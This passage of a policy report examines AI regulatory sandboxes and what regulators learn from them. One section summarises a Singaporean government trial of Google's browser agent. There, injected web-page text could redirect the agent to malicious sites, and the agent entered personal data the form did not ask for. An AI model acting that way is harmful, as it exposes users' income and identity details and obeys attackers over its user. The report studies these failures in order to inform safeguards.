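| Sandbox Express | Standard terms | Up to nine months | Reports every two months, with a list of problems |
| Driverless vehicle trials | Permission to use the road, and some exemptions | Set in each authorisation | Incident reports, and recorder data on request |
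| Global AI Assurance Sandbox | None | Up to three months | A published account of the method, without results |

MAS and LTA can insist on data because a firm cannot run its trial without their permission. IMDA can offer only guidance, introductions and publicity, and few companies would hand over evidence of their product's faults in return. A hospital that discovers a dangerous error in its chatbot can use the sandbox to fix it without having to explain itself to the health ministry. If the hospital expected the results to reach a regulator, it might choose an easier test or not test at all.

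Confidentiality may therefore lead to more testing, and more thorough testing, than disclosure would. Testing firms also benefit, since they can try their methods on a real product and meet potential customers.

IMDA learns how companies test but not how their products perform. The published case studies show that a pair measured hallucination, and with which tools, but not whether the application passed. If two hospitals found the same fault, neither would have to tell the other or IMDA, even if the fault came from a foundation model that hundreds of other applications use. Comparison is harder still because each test must add something new, so IMDA has little reason to admit a second product of the same type under the same conditions.

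The public receives no more information than IMDA does. The overview lists permission to advertise participation as one of the benefits, but customers could easily mistake participation for a pass. IMDA issues no certificate, and no one can tell from the published material whether a participant passed.

### AI agents on government websites

The government took part in a separate trial, the AI Agents Sandbox, so it saw what happened. The trial ran for about four months from August 2025. Google worked with three public bodies: IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), and GovTech, which builds the government's digital services. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Google Cloud's AI Asia Event* that Google would give agencies early access to Project Mariner, an agent that can operate a computer.

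Such an agent looks at screenshots, decides what to do next, and then clicks or types as a person would. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), a summary of the four partners' joint report, describes three uses.

The first was checking government websites for faults. The partners planted dead pages, filler text and wrong addresses, and the agent correctly identified them. It also checked whether a site's search function returned results within a set time. Planting faults is a sound way to test the agent because the testers know the right answers beforehand, but it measures only how many known faults the agent finds. A team that wanted to use the agent would also need to know its false-alarm rate, which CSA's summary does not include.

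In the second use, the agent tested chatbots for safety by typing in prompts and recording the replies. According to Fintech News Singapore, it entered prompts with close to full accuracy, even in different languages and formats. This saves staff a lot of tedious work, but someone still has to judge whether the chatbot's replies are safe. The main difficulty was that content filters in the agent's underlying model blocked some of the test prompts as harmful. A safety test needs harmful prompts, so the work stopped until the partners had dealt with the filters.

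The third use was helping people apply for social assistance. The agent guided users through the application from start to finish and prompted them about missing or inconsistent information, such as incomplete financial details. The partners also identified points where a human should step in, such as when the agent lacks the information to fill in a field.

The most worrying failures also appeared here. In one test, the partners gave the agent personal information that the form did not require. In a significant number of cases the agent entered some of it anyway, and it only occasionally asked first. A careful human helper would leave this information out so that it could not leak later. The agent's screenshots could also capture bank details or identity numbers that happened to be on the screen.

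CSA names indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as an advertisement on a web page, as the most prominent security risk. The agent processes its user's request and the page together, and has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions come from its user. The partners tested this on the website checks and the assistance applications. Injected text could make the agent treat the malicious action as a necessary step in its task. CSA warns that an attacker might even get the agent to run harmful code.

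The agent also sometimes treated text on a page as an instruction and went to other, potentially malicious websites. This is a serious failure for someone applying for social assistance, because the agent may have their income, address and identity number at that point.

The partners recommend that a human approve risky actions beforehand, while less risky ones can go ahead and be reviewed later if they can be undone. They want safeguards in the model, in the organisation's own systems and on the user's side, because no single layer will catch everything. They also point out that websites were built for people, so identity checks and access controls may have to change before agents can use them reliably.

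Google supplied the agent and helped to write the findings, but the report still describes failures openly. Its weakness is that the agent was already several months old when the summary appeared on 20 May 2026, because testing had ended around December 2025. Newer models may resist more of these attacks, though people also trust them with more.

### From trials to guidance and accreditation

Singapore's testing programmes have produced guidance more than law. The Starter Kit is the guidance most directly linked to the trials. Participants in the assurance sandbox can ignore any part of it, but IMDA asks which parts they found irrelevant and why. It also asks those who choose other software over its free testing tools to explain their choice. Testers can give useful answers without sharing their test results, for example by explaining that a method was too slow or did not work in Thai. IMDA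 hopes that this experience will eventually inform technical standards.

IMDA published a separate framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the framework advises organisations to limit what an agent can do and which data it can access, require human approval at set points, test agents before use and monitor them afterwards. IMDA is also writing guidelines for testing agents, building on the Starter Kit.

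It is harder to show that the sandbox with Google shaped this framework. The advice matches the failures that the partners found, and IMDA took part in both. In October 2025, while the trial was still running, Teo told parliament that the government was reviewing its frameworks for AI agents and running trials to learn what responsible use requires (Workers' Party, *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions*, 2025). *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*, from Teo's ministry, MDDI, also presents the sandbox as a way to find out how governance frameworks may need to change. But IMDA consulted several large technology companies and testing firms when developing the framework, and much of the advice would have been sensible without the trial.

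The link is clearer in the material that followed in May 2026. IMDA added case studies from companies such as PwC, Workday and Tencent to the framework, and published advice on OpenClaw, a popular AI agent with few built-in security controls. It based that advice partly on the practical experience of GovTech and CSA, the other two agencies in the sandbox with Google.

All of this is voluntary. Teo was asked in the same parliamentary question whether the government would legislate for AI agents, and pointed to existing laws on data protection, fair treatment at work and broadcasting, and to guidelines for healthcare, finance and legal services.

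Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. It will recognise testing firms that have proven technical skills, and so help companies find a competent one. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion, which wants to join, said accreditation would let testers prove that they are competent, are independent and follow a consistent process.

Accreditation suits the assurance sandbox because outsiders cannot see the test results and have to rely on the tester. Until now, they have had little way to tell a rigorous firm from a lenient one. However, an accredited tester may still depend on fees from the company whose product it is testing, and the accreditation applies only to the tester, not to the product.

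Six firms had expressed interest by the time of the announcement: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. All except PwC had tested applications in the sandbox's latest group, together carrying out 10 of its 13 tests.

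## What regulators learn from trials

A firm can learn everything it wanted to know from a trial while the regulator learns nothing. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, call what the firm learns "business learning" to distinguish it from regulatory learning. For example, a hospital in Singapore's assurance sandbox finds out where its chatbot fails, but the health ministry may never see the results.

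Regulatory learning depends on several steps, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

| Step | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| The trial yields data | Measurements of an outcome agreed in advance, with a baseline or a comparison group |
| The regulator receives the data | Logs, incident reports or a final report that includes the failures |
| Staff can interpret the data | Staff reproduce the firm's result, or find a mistake in it |
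| The finding is general enough to use | A similar result with another firm, place or AI model |
| A rule changes | The old and new texts, and an official explanation that cites the trial |
| Others can read the result | A public report with methods and numbers |

The number of rules amended after trials can understate what regulators learned, because a regulator that keeps a rule may have learned as much as one that changes it. The number can also overstate learning, because the ministry may have planned the change anyway.

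The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) advises regulators to be clear about the policy question each applicant raises, such as whether peer-to-peer lenders should come under the same rules as collective investment schemes. It calls the number of firms admitted a poor measure of success. One of its better suggestions is to count the firms that never entered the sandbox but now operate under a rule that changed because of a trial.

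### The British review of 2017

The FCA reviewed its sandbox in October 2017, after admitting two groups of firms. It had accepted 50 of 146 applications, and 41 of the accepted firms had tested or were testing. The other nine could not start, some because they failed to secure a partner. Every firm had an FCA case officer and had to file a final report, so the regulator received the data.

The quality of the data varied. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa. All its transfers took less than an hour, and it found its rates 5 to 50 per cent cheaper than the best alternative, but the firm made the comparison itself. A test of a savings tool was better designed because it compared users with a control group of similar customers. The users saved significantly more.

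The tests closest to today's AI trials involved automated financial advice. In one, customers received a recommendation immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable, so a human adviser had time to check it. This protected customers. Counting the advisers' corrections could also have given the algorithm's error rate, but the FCA's review does not report the number.

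Some of the most useful lessons came from problems that arose before tests began. Banks refused accounts to several firms, especially those working with digital ledgers or payments. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small test. The FCA learned that its own entry requirements were blocking experiments it wanted to encourage. It promised to use what it had learned in policymaking and supervision, but named no rule that it had changed as a result.

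Most of the measures of success in the FCA's review of its own sandbox concern the firms. Three quarters of the first group completed their tests, about 90 per cent of those were moving towards a wider launch, and around a third had significantly changed their business model. The FCA accepted that it was too early to judge the effect on competition. The review is good evidence that firms learned from the trials, but much weaker evidence that the trials changed British regulation.

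### What regulators told the World Bank

The broadest figures on regulatory learning come from the *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) by the World Bank and CGAP, a group that works on access to finance. They approached 62 financial regulators between February and April 2019 and received 31 responses, 27 of them complete, from 28 countries.

The World Bank reports that about 85 per cent of regulators said a sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable, and about 73 per cent said it had built their expertise in financial technology. About half said live testing had led to a change in regulation.

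At most 31 regulators responded, so half is about 15. Those with little to show may also have been less likely to reply. Some regulators may have concluded that their rules were fine, so the difference between 85 and 50 per cent is not in itself a sign of failure. All these figures are regulators' opinions of their own work, and "a change in regulation" could be anything from a new law to a clarified guideline.

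It is also hard to tell how much the trials contributed. Some policymakers told the World Bank that the changes came from talking openly with firms and giving them guidance. Discussion can be enough without a sandbox. Germany's financial regulators decided against one and held regular consultation meetings instead, and their contact with new firms led them to adjust their guidance, for example on directors' qualifications. Most contact between regulators and firms in the surveyed countries also took place outside sandboxes.

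The link between a trial and a rule is clearer in Malaysia. Its central bank ran a sandbox with two financial technology companies and seven banks to test ways of identifying customers remotely. One of the companies, MoneyMatch, verified customers through video calls and facial recognition, and finished its test in June 2019. That December the central bank published draft requirements for remote identification. An outsider can identify the rule, compare its subject with the trial's and check the dates. To show which requirements came from the trial, the central bank would also have to publish the trial's error rates and explain how it used them.

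Examples like this support CGAP's conclusion in *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* (2019) that sandboxes have helped regulators monitor markets and make incremental changes, but that it is unclear whether they transform anything. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, still finds very little empirical work on whether sandboxes are effective.

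The costs are slightly better known. Regulators' estimates in the 2019 survey ranged from 25,000 to 1 million US dollars, and many had badly underestimated what they would need. CGAP thinks three to five staff are enough in most cases, though some sandboxes have more than 30. Nobody can calculate a cost per rule change from these figures, because the survey did not reliably count the changes.

Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox and decided against it. Most of the applications it had received already fitted existing law, and the rest needed changes to the banking law. Since legislation is slow and uncertain, a firm could pass its trial and still be unable to operate. The bank set up a contact point for firms and an innovation lab instead.

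### The evidence from AI

In an early AI case from the United States, the online lender Upstart used machine learning and unusual data, such as applicants' education, to decide who should get a loan. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau worried that this might be unfair, so it ran the same applications through Upstart's model and a traditional one. In August 2019 it reported that Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more borrowers, at interest rates 16 per cent lower.

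Running both models on the same applications is a good design, but the World Bank overstates the outcome by treating it as having allayed concerns about bias. A model can approve more people overall and still treat one group worse than another. Only results broken down by group could rule that out.

Data protection authorities have more recent experience. Ruschemeier describes a study in which Regine Paul and Heidrun Åm examined the Norwegian authority's sandbox for responsible AI. They analysed documents and interviewed officials to look for conflicts between the authority's roles. An authority has an obvious conflict if it may later have to investigate a firm it advises. Interviews are a good way to find out how officials handle this, but they cannot show whether the firms' products became safer.

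Ruschemeier also concludes from such schemes that much depends on unwritten factors, including how an authority sees its role and how it communicates. These factors probably affect whether the regulator learns about problems, because a firm that expects a fine for admitting a fault has good reason to leave it out of a report.

The most detailed recent account is from Sweden. eSam's *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), from a cooperation programme of Swedish public agencies, describes a pilot with four rounds, each about one public-sector AI system:

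- a tool that suggests new occupations to jobseekers;
- a tool that summarises responses to government consultations;
- a system to support criminal investigations at the tax agency;
- a system that assesses whether people can pay their tax debts.

In each round, lawyers, AI developers, security specialists and managers held six to ten half-day meetings. They worked from a spoken description and a sketch of the planned system, and used a fixed list of questions to work out how the EU's AI Act applied. They did not test how well any system performed, and their conclusions were not binding. They left out data protection, cybersecurity and Swedish national law.

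The group found a gap in the AI Act. The Act places duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models, but not on suppliers of other AI models, which companies may sell as components. An agency might buy a transcription service that counts as low-risk on its own and build it into a high-risk system. The agency must then document how the whole system meets the high-risk requirements, but the supplier may refuse to provide the information about training data that the agency needs. This finding would apply to many agencies and products.

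eSam supports its claim of success mainly with participants' own statements. Several felt more confident about the law afterwards, and one said that the tax agency's existing documentation had turned out to be a good basis. Nobody measured what they knew beforehand. More concretely, the group published templates for the documentation that the Act requires, which other agencies can use. It also discussed its work with the European Commission's expert group on sandboxes and with the inquiry on adapting Swedish law to the Act, but eSam names no proposal that changed as a result.

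### Rule changes in the three countries

South Korea publishes the most useful counts of the three countries. Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* covers the position in April 2020, about 15 months after the first sandboxes opened. The government had finished changing the rules for nine of the 227 approved cases (4 per cent), had partly changed them for another 18, and was preparing revisions for 64 more. The completed and partly completed cases together made up 12 per cent of the total.

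For the ICT sandbox alone, the share had reached 37 per cent by September 2022. This suggests that regulators revise more rules as trials mature, though the earlier figure covers all the sandboxes. Counting revised regulations instead of projects gives a lower figure, about 21 for every 100 projects.

Neither set of figures gives the rate of rule changes per completed trial, because the totals include projects that had barely begun. Calculating that rate would require tracking all the projects approved in one year until their exemptions ended and counting how many had led to a new rule by then.

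Quarterly reports from Japan's economy ministry count certified plans and replies to firms but not the rule changes that followed, so the published totals do not allow even a rough estimate of how often rules change after trials. Individual cases show that official changes or clarifications followed at least five (15 per cent) of the 33 plans certified by March 2025: two for scooters, and one each for household appliances, the pedal motorbike and clinical research records.

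In Singapore, by contrast, most of the firms that MAS accepted into its financial sandbox left with a full licence, so they could eventually meet the existing rules. The World Bank recommends comparing the number of firms that adapt to existing rules with the number that need new rules. By that measure, the sandbox has been better at preparing firms for existing rules than at showing regulators which rules to rewrite. Measuring the rate of legal change would make little sense for the AI testing programmes, because they mainly inform voluntary guidance.

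### Eleven to fourteen months before rule-making starts

Even an informative trial may produce its results too late. In Japan, certification takes about eight months on average, and a trial of three to six months brings the total to 11 to 14 months. With the time allowed for the final report, ministers may wait 17 months for the full results.

Rule-making comes on top of that. It took up to six months for Panasonic's appliances and years for the electric scooters.

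AI developers replace their models much faster. Suppose a firm had approached the Cabinet Secretariat in late February 2025 with a product built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had just released. With an average wait, the firm would have received its certificate in late October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November, about a month into the trial, which would have ended between January and April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. By June 2026, when 落合, 中室 and colleagues wrote their opinion, Anthropic had released Fable 5.

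The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council's proposals for earlier trials and preset review deadlines would shorten the wait. But even with immediate certification, a six-month trial would last longer than several of the gaps between these models.

How long a trial's findings stay useful depends on what the trial was meant to establish. Measurements of a particular model, such as its error rate, its cost or the share of hostile prompts that get past its safeguards, go out of date fastest. If a regulator set a permitted use because one model gave wrong doses in 2 per cent of answers, the rule would soon rest on an obsolete number. A newer model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not.

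Findings about people and institutions last longer than findings about a particular model. If a trial shows that tired doctors stop checking a chatbot's answers, a better model may not change that habit, and may make it worse because its answers are right more often. Findings about the law last until the law changes. For example, the legal gap that the Swedish group found does not depend on which model an agency buys.

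A trial of an AI agent on Singaporean government websites showed that hidden instructions on a page could mislead the agent. This type of attack is likely to remain relevant, but its success rate has to be measured again for each model. If a regulator gets the test questions, the marking method and the limit for dangerous errors along with the result, it can have the firm repeat the test whenever the model changes. It should keep some questions secret so that developers cannot tune a model to pass.

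### Exit reports under the EU's AI Act

A regulator can also save time by reading what others have already found. The EU's AI Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the aims of its sandboxes and includes a procedure for sharing findings. Under Article 57, as adopted in 2024, the authority gives each participant an exit report on the activities, the results and what both learned.

The firm can use the report to help show that it complies with the Act. Ruschemeier notes that market surveillance authorities must take the report into account, but that this does not mean the product is presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission and the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, can read the report if the firm agrees. It becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree.

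This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also lets a firm keep an unflattering report private, so the published reports may be more favourable than the full set. Article 57 partly offsets this by requiring authorities to report every year on results, incidents and lessons, including possible revisions of the Act, and to publish the reports or summaries of them. A summary can warn other regulators about a type of failure without naming the firm, but it will seldom contain enough detail for them to check the finding.

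There may also be few reports to read. Ahern argues that firms may stay away from sandboxes because they worry about confidentiality, the sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules for them, and they leave without a presumption of conformity. Firms have other ways to prepare for the market, including harmonised technical standards. The Act also allows tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. These tests do little for regulatory learning, according to a study by Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes that Ruschemeier summarises.

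Authorities may also struggle to supervise the firms that do apply. Longo and colleagues warn that a lack of staff, expertise and technical infrastructure could limit the quality of the guidance and the number of projects. eSam adds that long queues for a sandbox could hold innovation back. It also found demand for technical help that the Act does not oblige authorities to provide, such as computing power or a check that a dataset contains no personal information. An authority that offers only legal discussion needs fewer engineers but will find it harder to judge a firm's test results.

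Differences in officials' expertise could also make the exit reports hard to combine, since two reports might differ because of the products or only because of the officials. Ahern expects national sandboxes to interpret the Act differently unless the EU coordinates them, and firms might then choose the most convenient country.

Longo and colleagues recommend joint sandboxes, in which several countries share staff and equipment. These could help regulators learn as well as cut costs. The Swedish group found that the same questions, such as what counts as an AI system, come up every time, and a joint team could answer them once for several countries. The team would also see more products of the same kind, so it would be more likely to notice when a fault in one firm's product appears in another's.

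## Who enters a sandbox, and how that distorts the results

Sandbox findings, even when pooled, cover only products whose makers chose to apply and then satisfied a regulator. Both conditions make participants unlike the rest of the market. The resulting distortion, called a selection effect, can make a type of AI product look safer or more dangerous than it is, even when every measurement in the trial is correct.

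### Why firms apply

*Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (Fahy, 2021) points out that the British sandbox requires time and paperwork from a firm, and that the firm has alternatives. The firm can apply for an ordinary licence, work under another company's licence, change the product so that it needs no licence, or launch anyway and accept the legal risk, as Uber did in many cities. Firms that launch anyway are probably less cautious than average, and no sandbox trial includes them.

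Fahy asked British financial technology firms why they would apply to a sandbox. Of more than 520 invited, 52 completed a questionnaire, an interview or both. In the interviews, the most common motives were speed and making sure they were following the law, which 13 of 21 firms mentioned. Ten mentioned reputation, and one called a place on the FCA's published list "absolutely gold for a start-up". In the questionnaire, the most common reason was to reduce risks to customers, which 16 of 36 firms gave.

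If these answers are honest, the sandbox attracts firms that care more than most about the law and their customers. But firms tend to give researchers reasons that make them look good, and the survey has its own selection effect because only about a tenth of the invited firms took part.

Participants also differ from the market in size and location. The FCA found that its sandbox was most popular in the first year with start-ups and firms that did not yet have a licence, and three quarters of the first cohort were in London. An established bank already has a licence and a reputation, so it has less to gain from joining.

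### Whom regulators admit

By the end of 2023, the FCA had accepted 172 of 629 sandbox applications, or 27 per cent. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 applications and accepted 14, though some of the others may still have been pending.

The FCA's refusals keep careless firms out. *DI-M02*, its page of statistics on all its innovation services, gives the reasons. In 2023/24, 48 per cent of declined applications failed to show how the product would help consumers or how the firm would protect them, and 45 per cent came from firms that were not ready, for example because they had made no real attempt to understand their legal obligations. An application could fail on several grounds.

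Other refusals may have the opposite effect on risk. The most common reason that year, given for 70 per cent of declined applications, was that the firm did not need the FCA's support, and 48 per cent were declined for not being innovative enough. The FCA turns away familiar products whose legal position is clear and keeps unfamiliar ones, whose risks are harder to predict. A typical participant may be an unusually careful firm with an unusual product, and it is unclear whether such a firm is safer than the market average.

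Admission is also stricter in some years and fields than in others, which makes it hard to compare trials across them. In 2024/25, the FCA accepted 53 per cent of the applications it assessed, up from 29 per cent the year before. It has also accepted AI applications at a higher rate than those in most other fields. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of the same services, gives an acceptance rate of 48 per cent for AI up to the end of 2023, against 34 per cent overall and 23 per cent for consumer investment. The AI proposals may have been better, or the FCA may have been keener to see them.

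### More capital after entry

Two groups of economists have tried to separate the British sandbox's effect on firms from differences in the kind of firm it admits. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) reports the more favourable result. Firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 per cent. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting.

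The working version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), explains the funding analysis in detail. The FCA admitted five groups of firms between November 2016 and April 2019, so the economists could compare firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later. Because all of these firms wanted to take part and satisfied the FCA, the comparison avoids much of the difference between participants and the rest of the market.

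The economists used PitchBook, a commercial database, for data on investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019. They left out large companies and firms with missing data, which reduced the sample from the 118 firms the FCA had accepted to 56. They compared each firm with its own record before entry and allowed for events that affected a whole industry in a particular quarter.

They also compared 54 participants with 158 fintech firms outside the sandbox. They chose these firms from a random sample of about 1,400 to match the participants on age, location, industry, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive. Participants' capital rose 15.1 per cent relative to this group, almost the same as the earlier estimate.

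The 50 per cent figure is a relative increase. The chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a summary by the same economists.

The 15 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on the unit of money. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists analysed the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. On that scale, a rise from nothing to a million dollars counts as 13.8 if the amounts are in dollars, but as 0.7 if they are in millions. Models designed for data with many zeros also gave a positive effect, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

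Cornelli and colleagues accept that admission is not random, and they ran several tests for selection:

- Firms in different groups were broadly alike before entry, with a few exceptions, such as more male chief executives in the third group.
- Firms about to enter were not already raising more than firms that entered later.
- Controls for events in each industry doubled the share of variation that the model explained, without reducing the estimated effect. This suggests that similar influences the economists could not measure would not remove it either.
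- The effect remained when they allowed for changes in how much each investor had to spend, so a general surge of money into fintech cannot explain it.

None of these tests rules out a coincidence of timing. A firm may apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also when it would look for investors. Its funding would then jump at about the time of entry even if the sandbox did nothing, and the tests would find no earlier rise. A firm also has to survive until its entry date to take part, so a comparison of survival rates is fair only if the other firms had lasted as long.

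The gain was strongest in the first two quarters after entry. Young and small firms benefited most, and firms whose chief executives had a background in law or finance benefited less. First-time investors became more common, especially American ones. The economists conclude that the FCA's advice reduces legal costs and that admission signals quality to investors. If they are right about the signal, part of the gain exists only because the FCA is selective, since investors would learn nothing from admission if it accepted every applicant.

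### Better firms, but no measurable improvement

The second study, by Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, is less favourable about participants and more favourable about their industries. For participants, the economists used a model of this form:

outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

β measures how participants differ from similar firms outside the sandbox, and γ measures how participants change after they enter. If the FCA simply picks good firms, β will be positive and γ close to zero.

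The study paired each sandbox participant with a high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year, which gave 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 with fundraising data. Participants had 22 employees on average, against 11 for the matched start-ups, and raised capital in 17.4 per cent of quarters, against 12.8 per cent. But neither their size nor their fundraising rose significantly after they entered the sandbox.

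After start-ups entered the sandbox, the number of new high-growth firms in the same industry rose two and three quarters later, and more firms outside the sandbox raised capital four quarters later. One possible reason is that other firms imitated the entrants. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

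The evidence for these wider benefits is only suggestive. Hellmann and colleagues tested each quarter from a year before entry to a year after, and the results were significant in only some of the later quarters, so chance may partly explain them. A boom in one industry could also have increased entry into both the sandbox and the market.

### How both results can hold

The two studies' findings on participants differ less than their conclusions suggest, because Hellmann and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to contradict Cornelli and colleagues' result. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that the chance of raising capital in a quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry, with a statistical uncertainty range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The 3-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range.

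The studies also cover different periods. Hellmann and colleagues followed participants for up to three years, and their fundraising data cover more than ten quarters after entry on average. Cornelli and colleagues found no significant gain once they excluded the first year. Averaging over three years would dilute a gain that lasts only a few quarters. Hellmann and colleagues suggest the results may also differ because the two models treat characteristics such as a firm's age differently.

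The FCA may therefore select better firms and also make them more attractive to investors for a while.

Neither study measures safety. The outcomes they measure are benefits to the firm, namely capital, staff, patents and survival, and a lender that misleads its borrowers could do well on all of them. Cornelli and colleagues say in their VoxEU article that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. A study of safety would have to compare complaints, compensation and incidents at participants with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. The finding that participants were larger than similar firms is still relevant to safety trials, because a larger firm can usually spare more people for testing.

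### How selection can halve the apparent rate of harm

Suppose that 100 developers sell a similar AI product, each with the same number of uses. Eighty are careful, and their products cause harm in 1 per cent of uses. Twenty are careless, and theirs cause harm in 10 per cent. The average for the market is:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

Now suppose that a sandbox admits 20 of these developers, 19 careful and one careless. The average in the sandbox is:

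0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The regulator would see about half the true incident rate, even though every incident had been reported correctly. More uses by the same 20 developers would make the regulator more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

A regulator that knew which developers were careless, and how common they were in the market, could correct the figure. It would work out a separate rate for each type and then weight the two rates by their shares of the market, which gives 2.8 per cent again. To do this with a real product, it would need three kinds of data:

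- **A sign of carefulness that it can record before the trial**, for developers inside and outside the sandbox. Past incidents might serve, or whether the developer tests each new version before release.
- **Each type's share of all uses**, because developers differ in size. If the 20 careless developers accounted for half of all uses, the market rate would be 5.5 per cent.
- **Incident counts from some developers outside the sandbox**, using the same definition of harm, to check that developers of the same type cause harm at the same rate inside and outside.

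The outside counts matter because a careless developer may behave better under supervision. If its rate fell to 4 per cent during the trial, the weighted figure would be only 1.6 per cent.

Even with all these data, the correction can be fragile, because the rate for careless developers comes from a single participant. If that participant's rate were 5 or 15 per cent instead of 10, the corrected average would be 1.8 or 3.8 per cent. If the sandbox had admitted no careless developers, no weighting could recover the true rate.

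Regulators have some information about firms outside the sandbox from the applications they did not accept. The FCA had 457 such applications by the end of 2023, and tracking complaints against those firms would be a cheap way to start. A regulator with more suitable applicants than places could also choose among them at random and follow both those admitted and those left out. That would show the effect of the sandbox itself, but would provide no information about firms that never apply.

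### Who takes part in the three countries

In South Korea, the typical participant varies by sandbox, and established financial institutions dominate the financial one. They account for 818 of the 1,035 services approved by late January 2026 (79 per cent), according to Venture Square's *Startup Alliance publishes report analyzing 1,035 innovative financial services*. Start-ups account for 10 per cent and fintech companies for 4 per cent. Only 404 of the services had launched, so any evidence from real customers comes from this smaller group.

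By contrast, Asia Economy reports that the support centre at the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry helped 518 firms obtain exemptions over five years, and that 72 per cent of them were start-ups or other small and medium-sized firms. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the financial sandbox, which count a bank once for each approved service. Still, a rate of harm from the financial sandbox would mainly describe banks, which have compliance departments and long experience of supervision.

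South Korean authorities seldom reject an application outright. Joo's *Increasing Accessibility to Regulatory Sandbox* reports 278 applications, 195 approvals, 50 withdrawals and 13 rejections for 2019. A count of rejections alone leaves out the firms that withdrew, some of which may have learned that they needed no exemption, while others may have given up.

Smaller firms find the process harder. *Moon Administration, Regulatory Innovation Only in Words... Low Processing Rate* (Jang and Moon) cites an official who said that large firms arrive with their legal review already done, while small ones take longer. *They Said They Would Really Let Us Do Business* (Moon and Jang, 2020) reported that firms did not dare to apply if their projects faced strong opposition from other interests. If nobody tests these products, regulators cannot find out whether they are dangerous or merely controversial.

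In Japan, small and medium-sized firms submitted nine of the 21 sandbox plans (43 per cent), by the economy ministry's count. They received 191 of the 302 grey-zone replies (63 per cent), so they make up a larger share of the firms that ask how the law applies than of the firms that run trials. Firms that abandon a plan during the long consultation appear in neither count. Japan has had only one trial labelled AI, which is too few to estimate a rate of harm for AI products, even with a correction for which firms enter.

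In Singapore, MAS turned away firms that did not need its sandbox, so the products that remained were harder to fit into existing rules. Companies volunteer for the assurance sandbox, and one that suspects its chatbot would fail has little reason to pay for a test.

Google is the clearest case of a frontier developer having its own system tested. Its AI agent was tested in the trial on Singaporean government websites, but Google took part as a partner rather than an applicant under supervision. The partners tested the agent on a few everyday tasks and did not try to establish everything the underlying model could do. The assurance sandbox tests only applications, so the developer of the foundation model need not take part.

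No Japanese trial appears to have tested a foundation model. In South Korea, KT and Naver develop their own large AI models, but their approvals to send official notices to people's phones did not involve testing those models.

Frontier developers have little reason to apply. A sandbox mainly offers permission to put a product on the market, and their general-purpose chatbots are already available in all three countries. The firms that need this permission mostly build specialised products in regulated fields such as medicine and finance.

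### When selection matters less

Selection matters much less if the aim is to discover what can go wrong rather than how often it does. One agent was enough to show that hidden instructions on a web page can misdirect an agent, and it did not have to be typical. If a careful developer's product fails in some way, less careful developers should check theirs for the same problem.

The strength of this argument depends on where the failure comes from. Suppose each of the 20 developers in the example contributes 500 uses, and a particular fault appears once in every 1,000 uses. If the fault comes from a foundation model they all share, the trial's 10,000 uses will almost certainly reveal it, whichever developers take part.

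But if the fault appears only when a developer has skipped a basic check, only the careless developer's 500 uses can reveal it. The chance that they do is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. A representative group of 20 would include four careless developers, raising the chance to about 86 per cent. A trial that finds no such fault is therefore weak evidence that the market is free of it.

Knowing that a failure is possible may be enough to justify a warning or a cheap test. An expensive requirement, such as having a doctor approve every answer, is harder to justify without knowing how often the harm occurs, and the regulator again needs data from outside the sandbox to find that out.

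A regulator can find more kinds of failure by recruiting a varied group of participants instead of waiting for applications. South Korea's planned sandbox, where officials recruit the firms, could do this by including different foundation models, inexperienced developers and difficult groups of users. The most careless developers would probably still decline, so to learn about their products, regulators would need powers to inspect them or demand incident reports, whether or not the developers had applied to a sandbox.

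## Capture and favouritism

Officials who recruit sandbox participants, help design their trials and read their reports may work with the same few firms for years. They learn a lot this way, but they also risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. A sandbox could lead to capture in four ways, even without bribery, and each would leave different evidence.

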